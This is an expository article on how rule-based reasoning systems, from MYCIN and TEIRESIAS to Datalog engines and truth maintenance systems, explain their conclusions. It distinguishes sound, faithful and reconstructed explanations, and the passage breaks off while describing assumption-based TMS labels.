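# How rule-based reasoning systems explain the conclusions they derive

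## Rules, derived sentences and what an explanation can be faithful to

A rule-based system is a computer program that stores facts and if-then rules, and adds new sentences to the store by applying the rules to the facts. In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers built well-known examples called expert systems, which gave specialist advice. The most famous is MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. Datalog, a rule language that grew out of logic programming in the 1980s, applies the same idea to databases. Programmers now use it to analyse software and networks and to reason over very large collections of facts.

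Each sentence that a rule-based reasoning system adds comes from an identifiable rule and identifiable premises, which the system can show to the reader. Méndez, Gerlach and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming*, call these systems inherently explainable for that reason. The description is fair, but "Why does the system contain this sentence?" can mean several different things, and a good answer to one version of the question can mislead a reader who meant another. An example with three facts and two rules shows how.

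### Facts, rules and firings

A fact is a sentence the system treats as true. In Datalog notation, it consists of a predicate, which names a property or relation, followed by constants, which name particular things. For example, link(a,b) means there is a link from a to b. Some facts are given as input, and the system produces the others, which are called derived sentences.

A rule is an if-then statement that lets the system add a conclusion when the rule's premises hold. Most rules contain variables, so one rule covers many cases. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Milani and Pieris, 2026) gives the usual restriction that every variable in the conclusion must also occur in the premises, so a rule can never introduce an object that the input did not mention. Some other rule-based systems allow rules that trigger actions, such as deleting a fact, but the definitions here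 cover only rules that add conclusions.

A firing is one application of a rule to particular facts. The system replaces each variable with a constant, finds all the resulting premises in its store and obtains the conclusion. Zhao, Subotić and Scholz (2019), in *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog*, count a rule as fired in ordinary evaluation only if it yields a sentence the system did not already have. Here a firing counts even if the system already had the conclusion, which makes a difference in the following example.

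```
f1   link(a,b)
f2   link(b,c)
f3   link(a,c)

R1   reach(x,y)  if  link(x,y)
R2   reach(x,z)  if  reach(x,y) and link(y,z)
```

R1 makes every direct link a route. R2 extends a route by one more link.

### The forward-chaining loop

Forward chaining fires rules on known facts, round after round, until nothing new follows. Backward chaining starts from a question and looks for rules and facts that would answer it. The forward loop runs like this:

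1. Put the input facts in the store.
2. For each rule, find every way of replacing its variables with constants that turns all its premises into facts in the store.
3. Fire the rule once for each of these replacements and collect the conclusions.
4. Add to the store every conclusion that is not there yet.
5. If step 4 added anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Zhao and colleagues write one pass through steps 2 to 4 as an operator on the store I:

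Γ(I) = I ∪ { t : some rule has an instance with conclusion t and all its premises in I }

The loop ends at a fixpoint, a store for which Γ(I) = I. For plain Datalog rules it always gets there, since the rules introduce no new constants and there are only so many sentences one can form from the old ones. Three constants allow nine different reach sentences. The loop adds three of them:

| Round | Rule | Premises | Conclusion | What happens to it |
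|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | f1 | reach(a,b) | the engine adds it |
| 1 | R1 | f2 | reach(b,c) | the engine adds it |
| 1 | R1 | f3 | reach(a,c) | the engine adds it |
| 2 | R2 | reach(a,b), f2 | reach(a,c) | already there; the engine discards it |

In round two the engine derives reach(a,c) again, from f1 and f2 by way of reach(a,b). An engine that keeps only new facts discards this second derivation, which is the run's only record of another route from a to c. Nothing else follows, so the loop stops after four firings, or three if we count only those that add a new fact.

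The table uses semi-naive evaluation, the standard method in working engines, which considers only firings that use at least one sentence from the previous round. The plain loop, called naive evaluation, would also fire R1 on f1, f2 and f3 again in round two, without deriving anything new.

Every sentence the loop adds follows from the input. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, proves this by contradiction for rules without variables. Suppose the loop adds a sentence that is false in some situation where all the facts and rules are true, and take the first such sentence. Its premises entered the store before it, so they are true. The rule that produced it then has true premises and a false conclusion, which contradicts the assumption that all the rules are true. The same proof applies to the rules here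 once constants have replaced the variables.

### Two proof trees for one sentence

A proof tree lays out one derivation. The derived sentence stands at the root, input facts stand at the leaves, and each inner node follows from the nodes directly below it by one firing. Ivliev, Krötzsch and Marx (2026), in *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies*, also label each inner node with the rule that fired, which is what a reader needs in order to check the step. The sentence reach(a,c) has exactly two proof trees:

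```
Direct tree                 Two-step tree

reach(a,c)                  reach(a,c)
   |  by R1                    |  by R2
   +-- link(a,c)   f3          +-- reach(a,b)
                               |      |  by R1
                               |      +-- link(a,b)   f1
                               |
                               +-- link(b,c)   f2
```

The support of a proof tree is the set of input facts at its leaves. The direct tree has the support {f3}, and the two-step tree has the support {f1, f2}. Database researchers call the set of all supports of a sentence its why-provenance.

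*The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2023) points out that trees and supports need not match one to one. If we add a fourth link, from c back to a, a route from a to c can go round the circle any number of times. Then reach(a,c) has infinitely many proof trees but only five supports, because the leaves of every tree come from the same four facts.

*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) shows which trees an engine takes into account, for versions of the loop that carry extra information with each fact. Naive evaluation corresponds to the set of all trees, while semi-naive evaluation corresponds only to those in which every subtree is as shallow as possible for the sentence at its top. The direct tree needs one layer of firings and the two-step tree needs two, so semi-naive evaluation accounts for the direct tree alone. Any engine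 that uses semi-naive evaluation without extra bookkeeping would lose the second derivation in the same way.

The order in which rules are applied also affects how a sentence is derived. The procedure that Poole and Mackworth (2010) teach in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 5.2* adds one sentence at a time by picking any rule instance whose premises are in the store and whose conclusion is not. Suppose it picks R1 on f1, and then R2 on reach(a,b) and f2. It then never uses f3, because the only conclusion f3 could yield, reach(a,c), is already in the store. The final store is identical to the one in the table, but reach(a,c) was derived through the other tree.

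### Three questions behind one "why"

Someone who asks why the system holds reach(a,c) may want to know what entails it, meaning which facts and rules, if true, guarantee that it is also true. The answer depends on logic and not on how the program runs, so both trees are correct answers whichever engine is used and whatever order it works in.

They may instead want to know which steps the program took in a particular run. The answer differs between the round-by-round engine and the one-at-a-time procedure, even though both end up with the same sentences.

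They may instead want to know why anyone should believe R1 and R2. If link(x,y) means that a road leads from x to y, R2 is clearly fine. If it means that a bus runs from x to y at some time of day, R2 is doubtful for a passenger who has to arrive before midnight, because the last bus from b may leave before the first bus from a arrives. The proof trees look the same on either reading, so the passenger needs the rule rationale, which is the reason for believing the rule, as distinct from the reason it fired.

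Amzi's *Explanation*, a textbook chapter on building expert systems in the programming language Prolog, describes a car-repair program that is told that the engine turns over, the car will not start and the driver smells petrol. The program recommends waiting five minutes and trying again. When asked why, it prints the rule that links those three observations to that recommendation. The advice is correct for a flooded engine, but the rule contains nothing about what flooding is or why waiting cures it. The chapter adds that some rules have no deeper explanation, as when a bird guide tells two species of albatross apart by colour because that is how they are classified.

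The three questions are easy to confuse. *Knowledge-Level Explanation*, in the same textbook as the proof above, begins with doctors who are legally responsible for a treatment and must be convinced that the program's diagnosis is right. It proposes commands that let a user step through a proof, and claims that the same mechanism can justify the answer, explain how the system found it and help to debug the rules. One proof tree is often enough for the first two purposes, but debugging can require more, as the three links show.

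### Sound, faithful and reconstructed explanations

An explanation is sound if the facts and rules it cites entail the conclusion. It is faithful if it cites the steps the system actually used to reach the conclusion. Soundness is a matter of logic and faithfulness a matter of history, and an explanation can have both while the rules themselves are bad. (Logicians often reserve "sound" for arguments whose premises are true. The word is weaker here: f3 may be a typing error, and an argument from f3 can still be sound.)

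The explanation "a reaches c because of f3", given after the round-by-round run, is sound, since f3 and R1 entail reach(a,c). It is also faithful to the first derivation, since the engine added the sentence by firing R1 on f3. But it leaves out the second derivation. A user who discovers that f3 is a typing error will delete it, run the program again and find reach(a,c) still in the output, now derived from f1 and f2. The explanation contained nothing false, but the user read "because of f3" as "only because of f3", which neither soundness nor faithfulness guarantees.

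The same explanation would be sound but unfaithful if it were given after the one-at-a-time run that never used f3. An explanation can also be faithful but unsound. If a bug made the engine stop checking that y is the same point in both premises of R2, the engine could fire R2 on reach(b,c) and link(a,b) and add reach(b,b), which the facts do not entail. An accurate log of that step would be a faithful explanation of an unsound inference, and a programmer looking for the bug would want to see it.

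The term "faithful" comes from research on machine-learning models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a model will tend to produce plausible explanations, but they may not describe what the model did. The paper's example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes an accurate description of how the model decided from a correct argument for the answer.

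Faithfulness is hard to check for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on differing assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A rule engine's explanations are much easier to check, because one can compare them line by line with a log of the rules that fired, provided that someone has kept the log. Zhao and colleagues observe that standard forward evaluation stores no information about proof trees, which leaves the derived sentences without a record of how they were derived.

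The system can then still give a reconstructed explanation, which is an argument for the conclusion that it builds after the run instead of reading it off a trace. The University of Texas' *Explanation*, a course page on expert systems, describes a simple method for EMYCIN, the general-purpose version of MYCIN. The system takes all the rules whose conclusion matches the sentence in question, evaluates their premises, and reports the rules whose premises are true. For the three links, it would report R1 with f3 and also R2 with reach(a,b) and f2. This is more than the run kept, and it is a better answer for the user with the typing error than the faithful explanation.

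Careless reconstruction can produce a circular argument, which a trace cannot. If the example also has a point d, with links from c to d and from d back to c, a program that looks after the run for a rule yielding reach(a,c) may find R2 with reach(a,d) and link(d,c), both in the store. For reach(a,d), it may then find R2 with reach(a,c) and link(c,d). Each line is a correct rule instance with true premises, but the two links cited do not entail that a reaches anything.

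Zhao and colleagues avoid this by storing two numbers with each derived sentence, one identifying the rule that produced it and the other giving the height of its shallowest proof tree. Input facts have height 0. In the example, reach(a,c) has height 1 and reach(a,d) has height 2. The program that rebuilds the proof accepts only premises with a lower height than their conclusion, so it cannot use reach(a,d) to support reach(a,c) and must end at input facts. The proof it finds is sound and as shallow as possible. It may differ from the derivation that first added the sentence to the store, because the engine lowers the stored height whenever it finds a shallower derivation during the run.

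### What "why" means in each direction

Expert systems often ask users questions in the middle of a run, and users want to know the point of a question before they answer it. A backward chainer can explain the point by showing the goal it is pursuing, which a forward chainer lacks. Suppose a backward chainer is trying to find out whether a reaches c, and it asks the user about links instead of looking them up. It tries R1 first, whose premise is now link(a,c), and asks whether there is a link from a to c. If the user types "why", the program can print R1 together with the goal reach(a,c), which shows that answering yes would prove the goal.

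When the chain of rules is longer, the user can keep asking "why". *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* shows a program that is trying to establish whether a lamp is lit and asks about the position of a switch. The user asks "why" four times and gets four rules, each explaining why the one before was needed. To the fifth "why" the program replies, "Because that is what you asked me!" A "how" question goes the other way, from a conclusion down to its premises. Answering "why" is fairly simple to implement. In the system that Amzi describes, the chainer keeps a list of the rules it is currently working through, adding a rule number each time it goes one level deeper, so it can answer whenever a user asks.

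A forward chainer has no such list, because it has no goal. If a user asks why it derived reach(b,c) in the run above, the only available answer is that f2 was in the store and matched the premise of R1. There is no answer to what the derivation was for. reach(b,c) appears in neither proof tree of reach(a,c), and a backward chainer that started from reach(a,c) and found f3 would never have derived it.

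Middlesex University's lecture note *When to Use Forward and Backward Chaining* recommends backward chaining where explanation is important. This is good advice for questions asked during a run. Zhao and colleagues give it some further support by pointing out that backward evaluation computes proof trees as part of its ordinary work. The advice is weaker for questions asked after the run. If someone asks how reach(a,c) got into the store, the direct tree is the same whether the engine worked forward from f3 or backward from the question, provided the engine kept the tree.

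## Replaying the rules that fired: MYCIN and the shells that followed, from 1975

MYCIN chained backward from goals such as the identity of an organism, asking the doctor questions along the way. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the MYCIN project, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule as LISP code. The researchers realised at their weekly meetings that an English version of the rule would give a doctor part of the reason for a question. In 1973, this English version was the only explanation MYCIN offered.

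In the same year G. Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued that experts would need to see the steps and facts behind a deduction to correct them. Shortliffe's group agreed. They also expected explanations to win over ordinary doctors, and their later survey of physicians supported this. Randall Davis replaced the RULE command with WHY and added another, HOW. By 1975 the group was publishing on both. The commands became part of TEIRESIAS, Davis's companion program for examining and extending MYCIN's rules.

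Davis set out the design in a 1980 chapter titled *Explanation*. He assumed that a recap of what a program did can explain its behaviour if it has the right level of detail. A chess program that reports only that it "picked the best choice" gives almost no explanation, while a list of the processor's register operations would be too detailed to show how the program played chess. For MYCIN, he chose the attempt to apply a rule as the smallest unit worth reporting. He then altered the interpreter, the part of the program that chooses and applies rules, to record every attempt. He ranked accuracy above comprehensibility, and admitted that he had been tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive.

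### The history tree

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, call this record the history tree. Each node is a goal, with a note of how MYCIN pursued it, whether by asking the user or by trying rules. Beside each rule the interpreter recorded whether it succeeded and, if not, why. When a premise of a rule raised a new goal, that goal became a node below the one whose rule needed it. Part of one tree looks like this:

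```
identity of ORGANISM-1
|    asked:  question 7
|    rules:  009 (failed, clause 1) ... 003 (succeeded) ...
|
+-- gram stain of ORGANISM-1            needed by Rule 009
|        asked:  question 11
|        rules:  none
|
+-- category of ORGANISM-1              needed by Rule 003
    |    rules:  037 (succeeded) ...
    |
    +-- hospital-acquired?              needed by Rule 037
             asked:  question 15
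             rules:  none
```

The history tree is a rule trace arranged by goal. Unlike a proof tree, it also keeps the rules that failed, so the program can answer questions about steps it did not take.

### Turning rules into English

MYCIN's authors wrote its rules in a small language of 60 primitives, which are LISP functions for such jobs as joining premises, testing a value or recording a conclusion. Each primitive has a template, a pattern with blanks for its arguments. Rule 009 has two premises: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and it is a coccus, meaning that it is round. Its conclusion in LISP is:

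```
(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)
```

The template for CONCLUDE identifies the five arguments as the object under discussion, the attribute, its value, the certainty of the premises and the certainty factor. A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how strongly the conclusion holds if the premises are definitely true. The 800 stands for .8, and MYCIN prints the line as strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism is Neisseria. (The history tree above shows Rule 009 failing at clause 1, the gram stain. In the dialogue that goes with the tree, the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, so clause 2 should have failed. This looks like a slip in the example.)

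As Scott and colleagues point out, describing 60 primitives takes less work than describing every rule, and a new rule built from the same primitives needs no new text. The method also helps keep explanations faithful to the rules, because the English comes from the expression that the interpreter executes, so editing a rule also changes its explanation. A badly worded template can still mislead. The stock phrases for some tests proved unclear in use, so TEIRESIAS adds the numerical definition. For example, when a rule requires that a category be "not known with certainty", TEIRESIAS explains that the certainty must be at least .2 and less than 1.0.

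### WHY and HOW in one consultation

In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient's illness is a hospital-acquired infection. The doctor types WHY. The word could mean several things, so MYCIN first prints its interpretation that the doctor wants to know why this information matters.

To answer, MYCIN reads two neighbouring nodes of the history tree and the rule that links them. The lower node is the current goal, whether the infection is hospital-acquired. The upper node is the organism's category, and the link is Rule 037. MYCIN prints the upper goal and then the rule, separating the premises already established from those still open. The established premises are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The open premise is that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If that holds, there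 is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut. The rule also gives weak evidence (.1) for Pseudomonas aeruginosa, which MYCIN prints last because the upper goal is the category.

When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN explains the goal one level up. It is finding the organism's category to determine its identity, using Rule 003, which compares the organism with the known members of that category.

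HOW goes down the tree instead. MYCIN numbers the lines of its answers, so the doctor can type HOW followed by the number of the line about oxygen. MYCIN looks up which rules reached a conclusion about that attribute and finds that Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. When the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN finds an input fact, a node with a question number and no rules, and replies, "You said so [question 11]."

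MYCIN often keeps several derivations of one conclusion, whereas the Datalog engine discarded its second derivation of reach(a,c). A further rule can raise or lower the certainty of a conclusion, so MYCIN's interpreter usually tries every rule that bears on a goal. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) calls this strategy exhaustive evidence gathering. When asked how it concluded that an organism is E. coli, MYCIN lists the running total of certainty after each piece of evidence. The doctor's suggestion in answer to question 9 counted for .3, then Rule 021 raised the total to .47, Rule 084 to .55 and Rule 003 to .74.

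The exception is that MYCIN stops trying rules once a conclusion is certain. In one consultation, Rule 189 established with certainty 1.0 that a blood culture came from a sterile source, so MYCIN never tried Rule 178, which could have settled the same question. If Rule 189 turned out to be wrong, the record would not show whether Rule 178 would have led to the same conclusion.

Following a long chain of rules can mean asking WHY many times, so TEIRESIAS lets the user add a number. WHY 4, for example, covers four tenths of the distance to the top goal in a single answer. The distance across one rule is −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule that states a definition has CF = 1 and distance 0. With natural logarithms, a rule with CF = .9 has a distance of about 0.11 and one with CF = .2 about 1.61, so weak inferences make up most of the distance. Davis concedes in his chapter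 that the formula has no formal justification, because certainty factors are not probabilities, and that it ignores what the reader already knows. If the shortened answer is too obscure, the EXPLAIN command expands the same part of the chain.

### Why a conclusion is missing

Doctors could also type questions in English. MYCIN used a dictionary of about 1,400 entries to reduce the words to standard forms, then compared the result with about 50 patterns to identify the type of question. It then passed the question to one of its "specialists", short programs that each produced one type of explanation. For instance, one specialist explained how MYCIN had reached a value, and another explained how it had used a piece of information.

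For a question such as why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus, the specialist works in three steps:

1. It collects every rule that could have concluded streptococcus. MYCIN keeps a list, for each attribute, of the rules that conclude something about it, and the templates show which of them conclude this value.
2. It looks up in the history tree what happened to each of these rules.
3. It reports what stopped them.

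The published example has only one such rule, Rule 033. Its second clause requires the organism to be a coccus, and MYCIN had already recorded that clause as false, so it never tried the rule. When the doctor asks why the organism is not a coccus, MYCIN answers that the organism is definitely a rod, and that a definite value rules out all the others.

Circular reasoning, like a false clause, can stop a rule. If a user asks why MYCIN did not use Rule 112, it gives this reason and offers to show the circle. To find the organism's identity, MYCIN tried Rule 021, which depended on an earlier organism that might have the same identity. Rule 005 could help with that, but it required the organism's response to oxygen. Rule 031 could determine that response from the organism's category, but Rule 112 could determine the category only from the identity, which MYCIN was already trying to find.

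The University of Texas course page extends EMYCIN's method of re-evaluating the matching rules to "why not" questions, for which the program reports the first premise whose certainty is below 0.2. This explanation is reconstructed, and it would miss the reason Rule 112 was not used. The program would look for a false premise, but the interpreter had skipped the rule to avoid circular reasoning, and explaining that faithfully requires a record of the skip.

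Sometimes the doctor's question assumes something false. If the doctor asks why MYCIN did not conclude that the organism is E. coli when it did, the program ignores the negative and explains how it reached that conclusion.

### An interpreter that the explanations could not inspect

To explain why the interpreter did not try a rule, or what will happen next, a program needs information about the interpreter as well as the rules. Scott and colleagues list three ways to provide it. The explanation program can read the interpreter's code, it can consult a stored description of how the interpreter works, or programmers can build the knowledge into the explanation code. They chose the third, so each specialist's code contains the assumptions about the interpreter that its type of question requires.

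Davis's chapter reports the same limitation in TEIRESIAS, where almost any change to the way MYCIN chose and applied rules meant rewriting the explanation routines. Suppose a programmer changed the interpreter to stop working on a goal as soon as one rule had settled it with a certainty of .8. The list of rules that fired would still be accurate, because the interpreter itself writes it. But the answer to a HOW question can also include rules that MYCIN has not yet tried. In one of Davis's examples, it lists one rule that MYCIN has used, one that it is using now and one that it will try later. TEIRESIAS finds the later rules by simulating the interpreter with separate code. After the change, that code would still list rules that MYCIN was never going to try. The specialist for "why not" questions would have a similar problem, because its fixed set of reasons for a missing conclusion would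 not include stopping at .8.

So the explanations could become unfaithful even though the history tree was correct. The system would not detect this, and the unfaithful explanations would look just like the faithful ones.

Changes to the rules raise a smaller problem of the same sort. In the dialogue about hospital infection, the first clause of Rule 037 concerns the gram stain. In another example from the same paper, the first clause is that the category is not known, so the examples probably come from different versions of the rule. If the record holds only a rule's number, an explanation requested after the rule has been edited will show the new wording, even though the old version fired.

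Some of MYCIN's behaviour did not fit the tree of goals and rules. MYCIN asked some questions automatically, such as the site of a culture, because doctors expect to provide such facts at the start. No rule prompted these questions, so Davis wrote a special reply to WHY. For the site of a culture, the reply says that it is a standard attribute that is important to determine and may be useful later. It then rates the site as "very important" for identifying an organism and "significant" for deciding whether the organism is a contaminant, based on how many rules mention it. The ratings are accurate about the rules, but MYCIN did not count any rules before it asked. They are an explanation reconstructed afterwards, although WHY elsewhere answers from the trace.

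The explanations also do not show that some rule authors ordered the clauses of a rule so that MYCIN would investigate certain attributes first. Much of the drug selection, which had to limit the number of drugs and their side effects, was written in LISP code that TEIRESIAS could not explain.

### Following a wrong conclusion to a missing rule

In TEIRESIAS, explanation was also the first step in repairing the rules. A medical expert would run MYCIN on a difficult case, disagree with the result and trace the error through the record. Davis gives a complete session about a patient who has a bloodstream infection with a gram-negative rod. He created the fault for this session by deleting a rule and every reference to it.

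1. MYCIN names two likely organisms, E. coli and Pseudomonas aeruginosa. The expert rejects Pseudomonas and reports that two others, Klebsiella pneumoniae and Proteus non-mirabilis, are missing.
2. TEIRESIAS starts with Pseudomonas, since in Davis's experience the bug behind a false conclusion often causes other errors as well. It displays Rule 184, which produced the conclusion from four premises: the category is unknown, and the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative. The expert accepts the rule but replies that its first premise should have been false.
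3. TEIRESIAS finds no conclusion about the category in the record and asks what it should have been. The expert answers Enterobacteriaceae.
4. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that could have concluded this, with the clauses that failed. Rule 116 required an unknown gram stain, and Rule 050 required a hospital-acquired infection. The expert considers both rules correct and agrees that neither should have fired here, and confirms that a rule is missing.
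5. The expert types a new rule: if the infection is in the bloodstream and the culture comes from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misreads the two premises as four, and the expert corrects it. It then points out that most rules about the category that mention the infection and the site also mention where the organism entered the body. The expert accepts an extra premise, that it entered through the gut.
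6. TEIRESIAS adds the rule as number 383 and reruns the case with the stored answers. MYCIN now names E. coli, Klebsiella and Proteus.

A single rule corrected all three errors by letting MYCIN determine the category. Rule 184 then failed, which removed Pseudomonas, and another rule that needed the category succeeded and produced the two missing organisms.

The expert can also search alone. Davis's chapter shows the same case with HOW commands, starting from the premise that the category is unknown. During debugging, HOW also lists the rules that failed. Davis left these out for ordinary users because they rarely need them.

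The search works only if the explanation is faithful to the run. If TEIRESIAS had built a plausible argument for Pseudomonas afterward and cited some rule other than 184, the expert might have agreed with every line and still missed the fault. The most useful information in the session is about Rules 050 and 116, which did not fire and would not appear in any proof tree.

The session is only a demonstration, though, and does not show how often doctors could find errors that nobody had planted. The program addresses the expert as Dr. Davis, and Davis knew what was missing because he had deleted it himself. The method also assumes that the interpreter works properly. An expert who disagrees with a result but finds nothing wrong with any rule can report this, but only as a last resort. The rerun at the end covers only one patient, so it would not reveal whether Rule 383 gave bad advice about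 another.

Before TEIRESIAS stores a rule, it prompts the expert to record why the change was necessary. Members of the project had sometimes been astonished by an old rule and wondered how it came to be there. The expert wrote that Rule 383 was needed because MYCIN had failed to conclude a category, which let Rule 184 reach a wrong identity. A later maintainer can learn from this note which fault the rule repaired, but not the medical reason for believing the rule. William Clancey later made this gap the centre of his critique of MYCIN.

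### Shells, and text that an author attaches to a rule

MYCIN's explanation program contained very little medicine, so its developers could keep it when they removed the medical rules and turned the rest into EMYCIN, an expert-system shell (a program that supplies everything except the rules). *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (Van Melle, 1979) reports that developers had used EMYCIN in several areas of medicine and one branch of engineering. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of the field, found that many commercial shells offered minor variations on HOW and WHY. One, KEE, added graphical displays of the inference trace.

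A shell's explanations depend on how its users write their rules. Southwick notes that most expert systems contain rules for bookkeeping or efficiency, and clauses that only improve the order of the questions. All of these appear in the explanation because they were part of the run. He also describes Joe, a system by Wick and Slagle (1989) that stored the rule trace along with who had entered each piece of data and when, so that users could ask about those too.

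Forward-chaining shells could not copy WHY directly, since they have no goal above the current rule to point to. They can instead report each firing as it happens. KnowledgeWorks, a tool for writing rule-based programs in LISP, offers one way to do this. In LispWorks' example, a rule assigns trucks to loads. It fires if the load has no truck and is not yet at its destination, and if there is an empty truck in the same place with enough capacity. The programmer writes three pieces of text for the rule. The first explains why the rule may fire, the second what it does, and the third the ultimate reason, in this case that a customer requires the load to be moved.

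LispWorks' *Explanation Facility*, from the 2021 edition of the KnowledgeWorks manual, gives the complete code for an explanation program. The program stores each rule's explanation text under the rule's name. Just before a rule fires, a controlling rule looks up the text, fills in the names of the truck, load and destination, and saves the result with the cycle number. The explanation therefore accurately identifies which rule fired and which objects it fired on.

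MYCIN generates its English from the rule, while KnowledgeWorks prints text written by the rule's author, and nothing checks that this text fully matches the rule. An author who later changes the conditions has to remember to change the text as well. There are gaps even in the manual's examples, which are about a monkey that moves objects to reach a banana. The rule mb7, which makes the monkey pick up an object, requires an active goal of holding that object, and the monkey must be in the same place as the object with empty hands. The text that explains why the rule may fire mentions the place but leaves out the goal and the empty hands.

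The text for the ultimate reason is riskier. The reason given for mb7 is that the monkey needs the object "somewhere else", but the rule has no condition about moving anything. If the monkey's goal were only to hold a banana lying on the floor, the rule would fire and the program would print a false reason. But this kind of text can also supply a reason for acting that is missing from the conditions, such as the customer's order, which translating the rule into English could not produce.

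When a rule with no text attached fires, the program saves nothing, so that step is missing from the full printout. Each saved entry contains the cycle number, the rule's name and the three texts, but no link to the earlier firings that supplied the rule's premises. To find where a premise came from, a reader has to search back through the list.

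## Recording reasons for revision and debugging, 1979–1986

The MYCIN group recorded rule firings so that doctors could question them, while other researchers in the same years recorded them for the program's own use. A program that searches for a solution must make assumptions, and when one fails, it must identify the conclusions that depended on it. Jon Doyle designed an independent module for this job in his 1978 master's thesis at MIT. McAllester's review of the field, *Truth Maintenance* (1990), begins with that thesis. Doyle called the module a truth maintenance system (TMS) and published the design in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). The module records reasons but cannot determine whether anything is true, and Doyle (1983) later described "reason maintenance" as a less deceptive name.

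A puzzle in de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) shows how much computation such records can save. Three variables, x, y and z, can each be 0 or 1. The program computes a huge factorial from each, and the result for y must differ from the results for x and z. If the program tries all eight combinations in full, it computes 24 factorials. If it undoes its latest choice as soon as a check fails, as Prolog does, it computes 14. Eight of these repeat earlier computations, because the program erased their results when it undid a choice. A program that records which choice each result depends on can keep the results, so it computes only six factorials.

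### One current reason for each sentence

In Doyle's design, the problem solver applies the rules and passes its inferences to the TMS as justifications. The TMS treats each sentence as a symbol with no internal structure. To derive Q(a) from P(a) and the rule that every P is a Q, the problem solver matches the rule against the fact, and the TMS records only that one symbol follows from two others. The TMS keeps a node for each sentence, including the rules, and labels the node "in" if the system currently has a valid reason to hold the sentence and "out" if it has none. "Out" is weaker than "false" because a system with no reason to believe link(a,c) may also have no reason to deny it.

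For the three links, a problem solver that reports every firing supplies four justifications:

```
J1   reach(a,b)   from   f1, R1
J2   reach(b,c)   from   f2, R1
J3   reach(a,c)   from   f3, R1
J4   reach(a,c)   from   reach(a,b), f2, R2
```

A justification of this kind is valid when all its premises are in. A node can have several valid justifications, and the TMS chooses one of them as the current supporting justification. J3 arrives before J4, so it becomes the support of reach(a,c), while J4 stays on file. When the problem solver withdraws an input fact, the TMS relabels the nodes as follows:

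1. Label the withdrawn fact out.
2. Find every node whose current supporting justification uses that fact, then every node whose support uses one of those, and so on. Suspend the labels of all these nodes.
3. Search all the recorded justifications of each suspended node for one whose premises are all in. A suspended premise does not count as in. If there is such a justification, label the node in and make this its current support.
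4. Repeat step 3 until it changes nothing. Label the remaining suspended nodes out.

If f3 turns out to be a typing error and is withdrawn, the TMS suspends reach(a,c), the only node whose support uses f3. It then finds J4, whose premises are all in, so reach(a,c) stays in with a new reason.

Belief in reach(a,c) survives only because J4 was recorded. An engine that keeps only new facts would never have reported J4, and the TMS would label reach(a,c) out even though f1 and f2 still entail it. The TMS would be working correctly because, as de Kleer stresses, it determines belief from the justifications it has received so far, not from the problem solver's logic.

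The ban on suspended premises in step 3 prevents circular support, as in the earlier example with point d. Here f4 is the link from c to d, and f5 is the link from d back to c. The problem solver reports that reach(a,d) follows from reach(a,c) and f4, and that reach(a,c) follows from reach(a,d) and f5. If someone then withdraws both f2 and f3, these two justifications must not keep each other's conclusions in. The procedure above suspends both nodes, and since each can come in only after the other, both go out.

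Doyle's justifications can also list nodes that must be out, which lets the system hold a sentence by default. For example, it can hold that the road from a to b is open as long as it has no valid justification for the road being closed. Doyle calls a node with such support an assumption. When assumptions lead to a contradiction, the TMS traces the justifications back to them, picks one to retract, and creates a justification for one of the nodes that must be out for that assumption to hold. This method is called dependency-directed backtracking.

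Suppose the system assumes that the roads from a to b and from b to c are both open, and then learns that nobody can get from a to c through b. If the TMS picks the assumption about the first road as the culprit, it creates a reason for believing that road is closed, and part of that reason is that the second road is open. A user who asks why the first road is closed will get this reason. It accurately describes what the system did, but nobody has checked whether the road is closed, and the TMS could just as well have picked the other one.

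### A label for every set of assumptions

Johan de Kleer found the limits of this design while working on electronic circuits. His program LOCAL looked for faults by assuming that each component worked, predicting the circuit's behaviour and comparing the predictions with measurements. In a broken circuit at least one of these assumptions is false, so the program has to keep contradictory predictions at the same time to work out which components may be faulty. Doyle's TMS allows only one consistent state at a time, so it cannot compare two solutions. A sentence may also switch between in and out many times while the TMS resolves a series of contradictions.

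De Kleer's assumption-based TMS (ATMS) drops the single state. The system designer decides which sentences count as assumptions, and the ATMS gives every node a label, which lists the sets of assumptions from which the node follows. If the three input facts are assumptions and the rules are taken for granted, the labels are:

```
reach(a,b)    {f1}
reach(b,c)    {f2}
reach(a,c)    {f3}   {f1,f2}
```

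To compute a label, the ATMS takes each justification of the node and forms every union that contains one set from the label of each premise. If the premises have labels L1 to Lk, the candidates are

{ E1 ∪ … ∪ Ek : E1 ∈ L1, …, Ek ∈ Lk }

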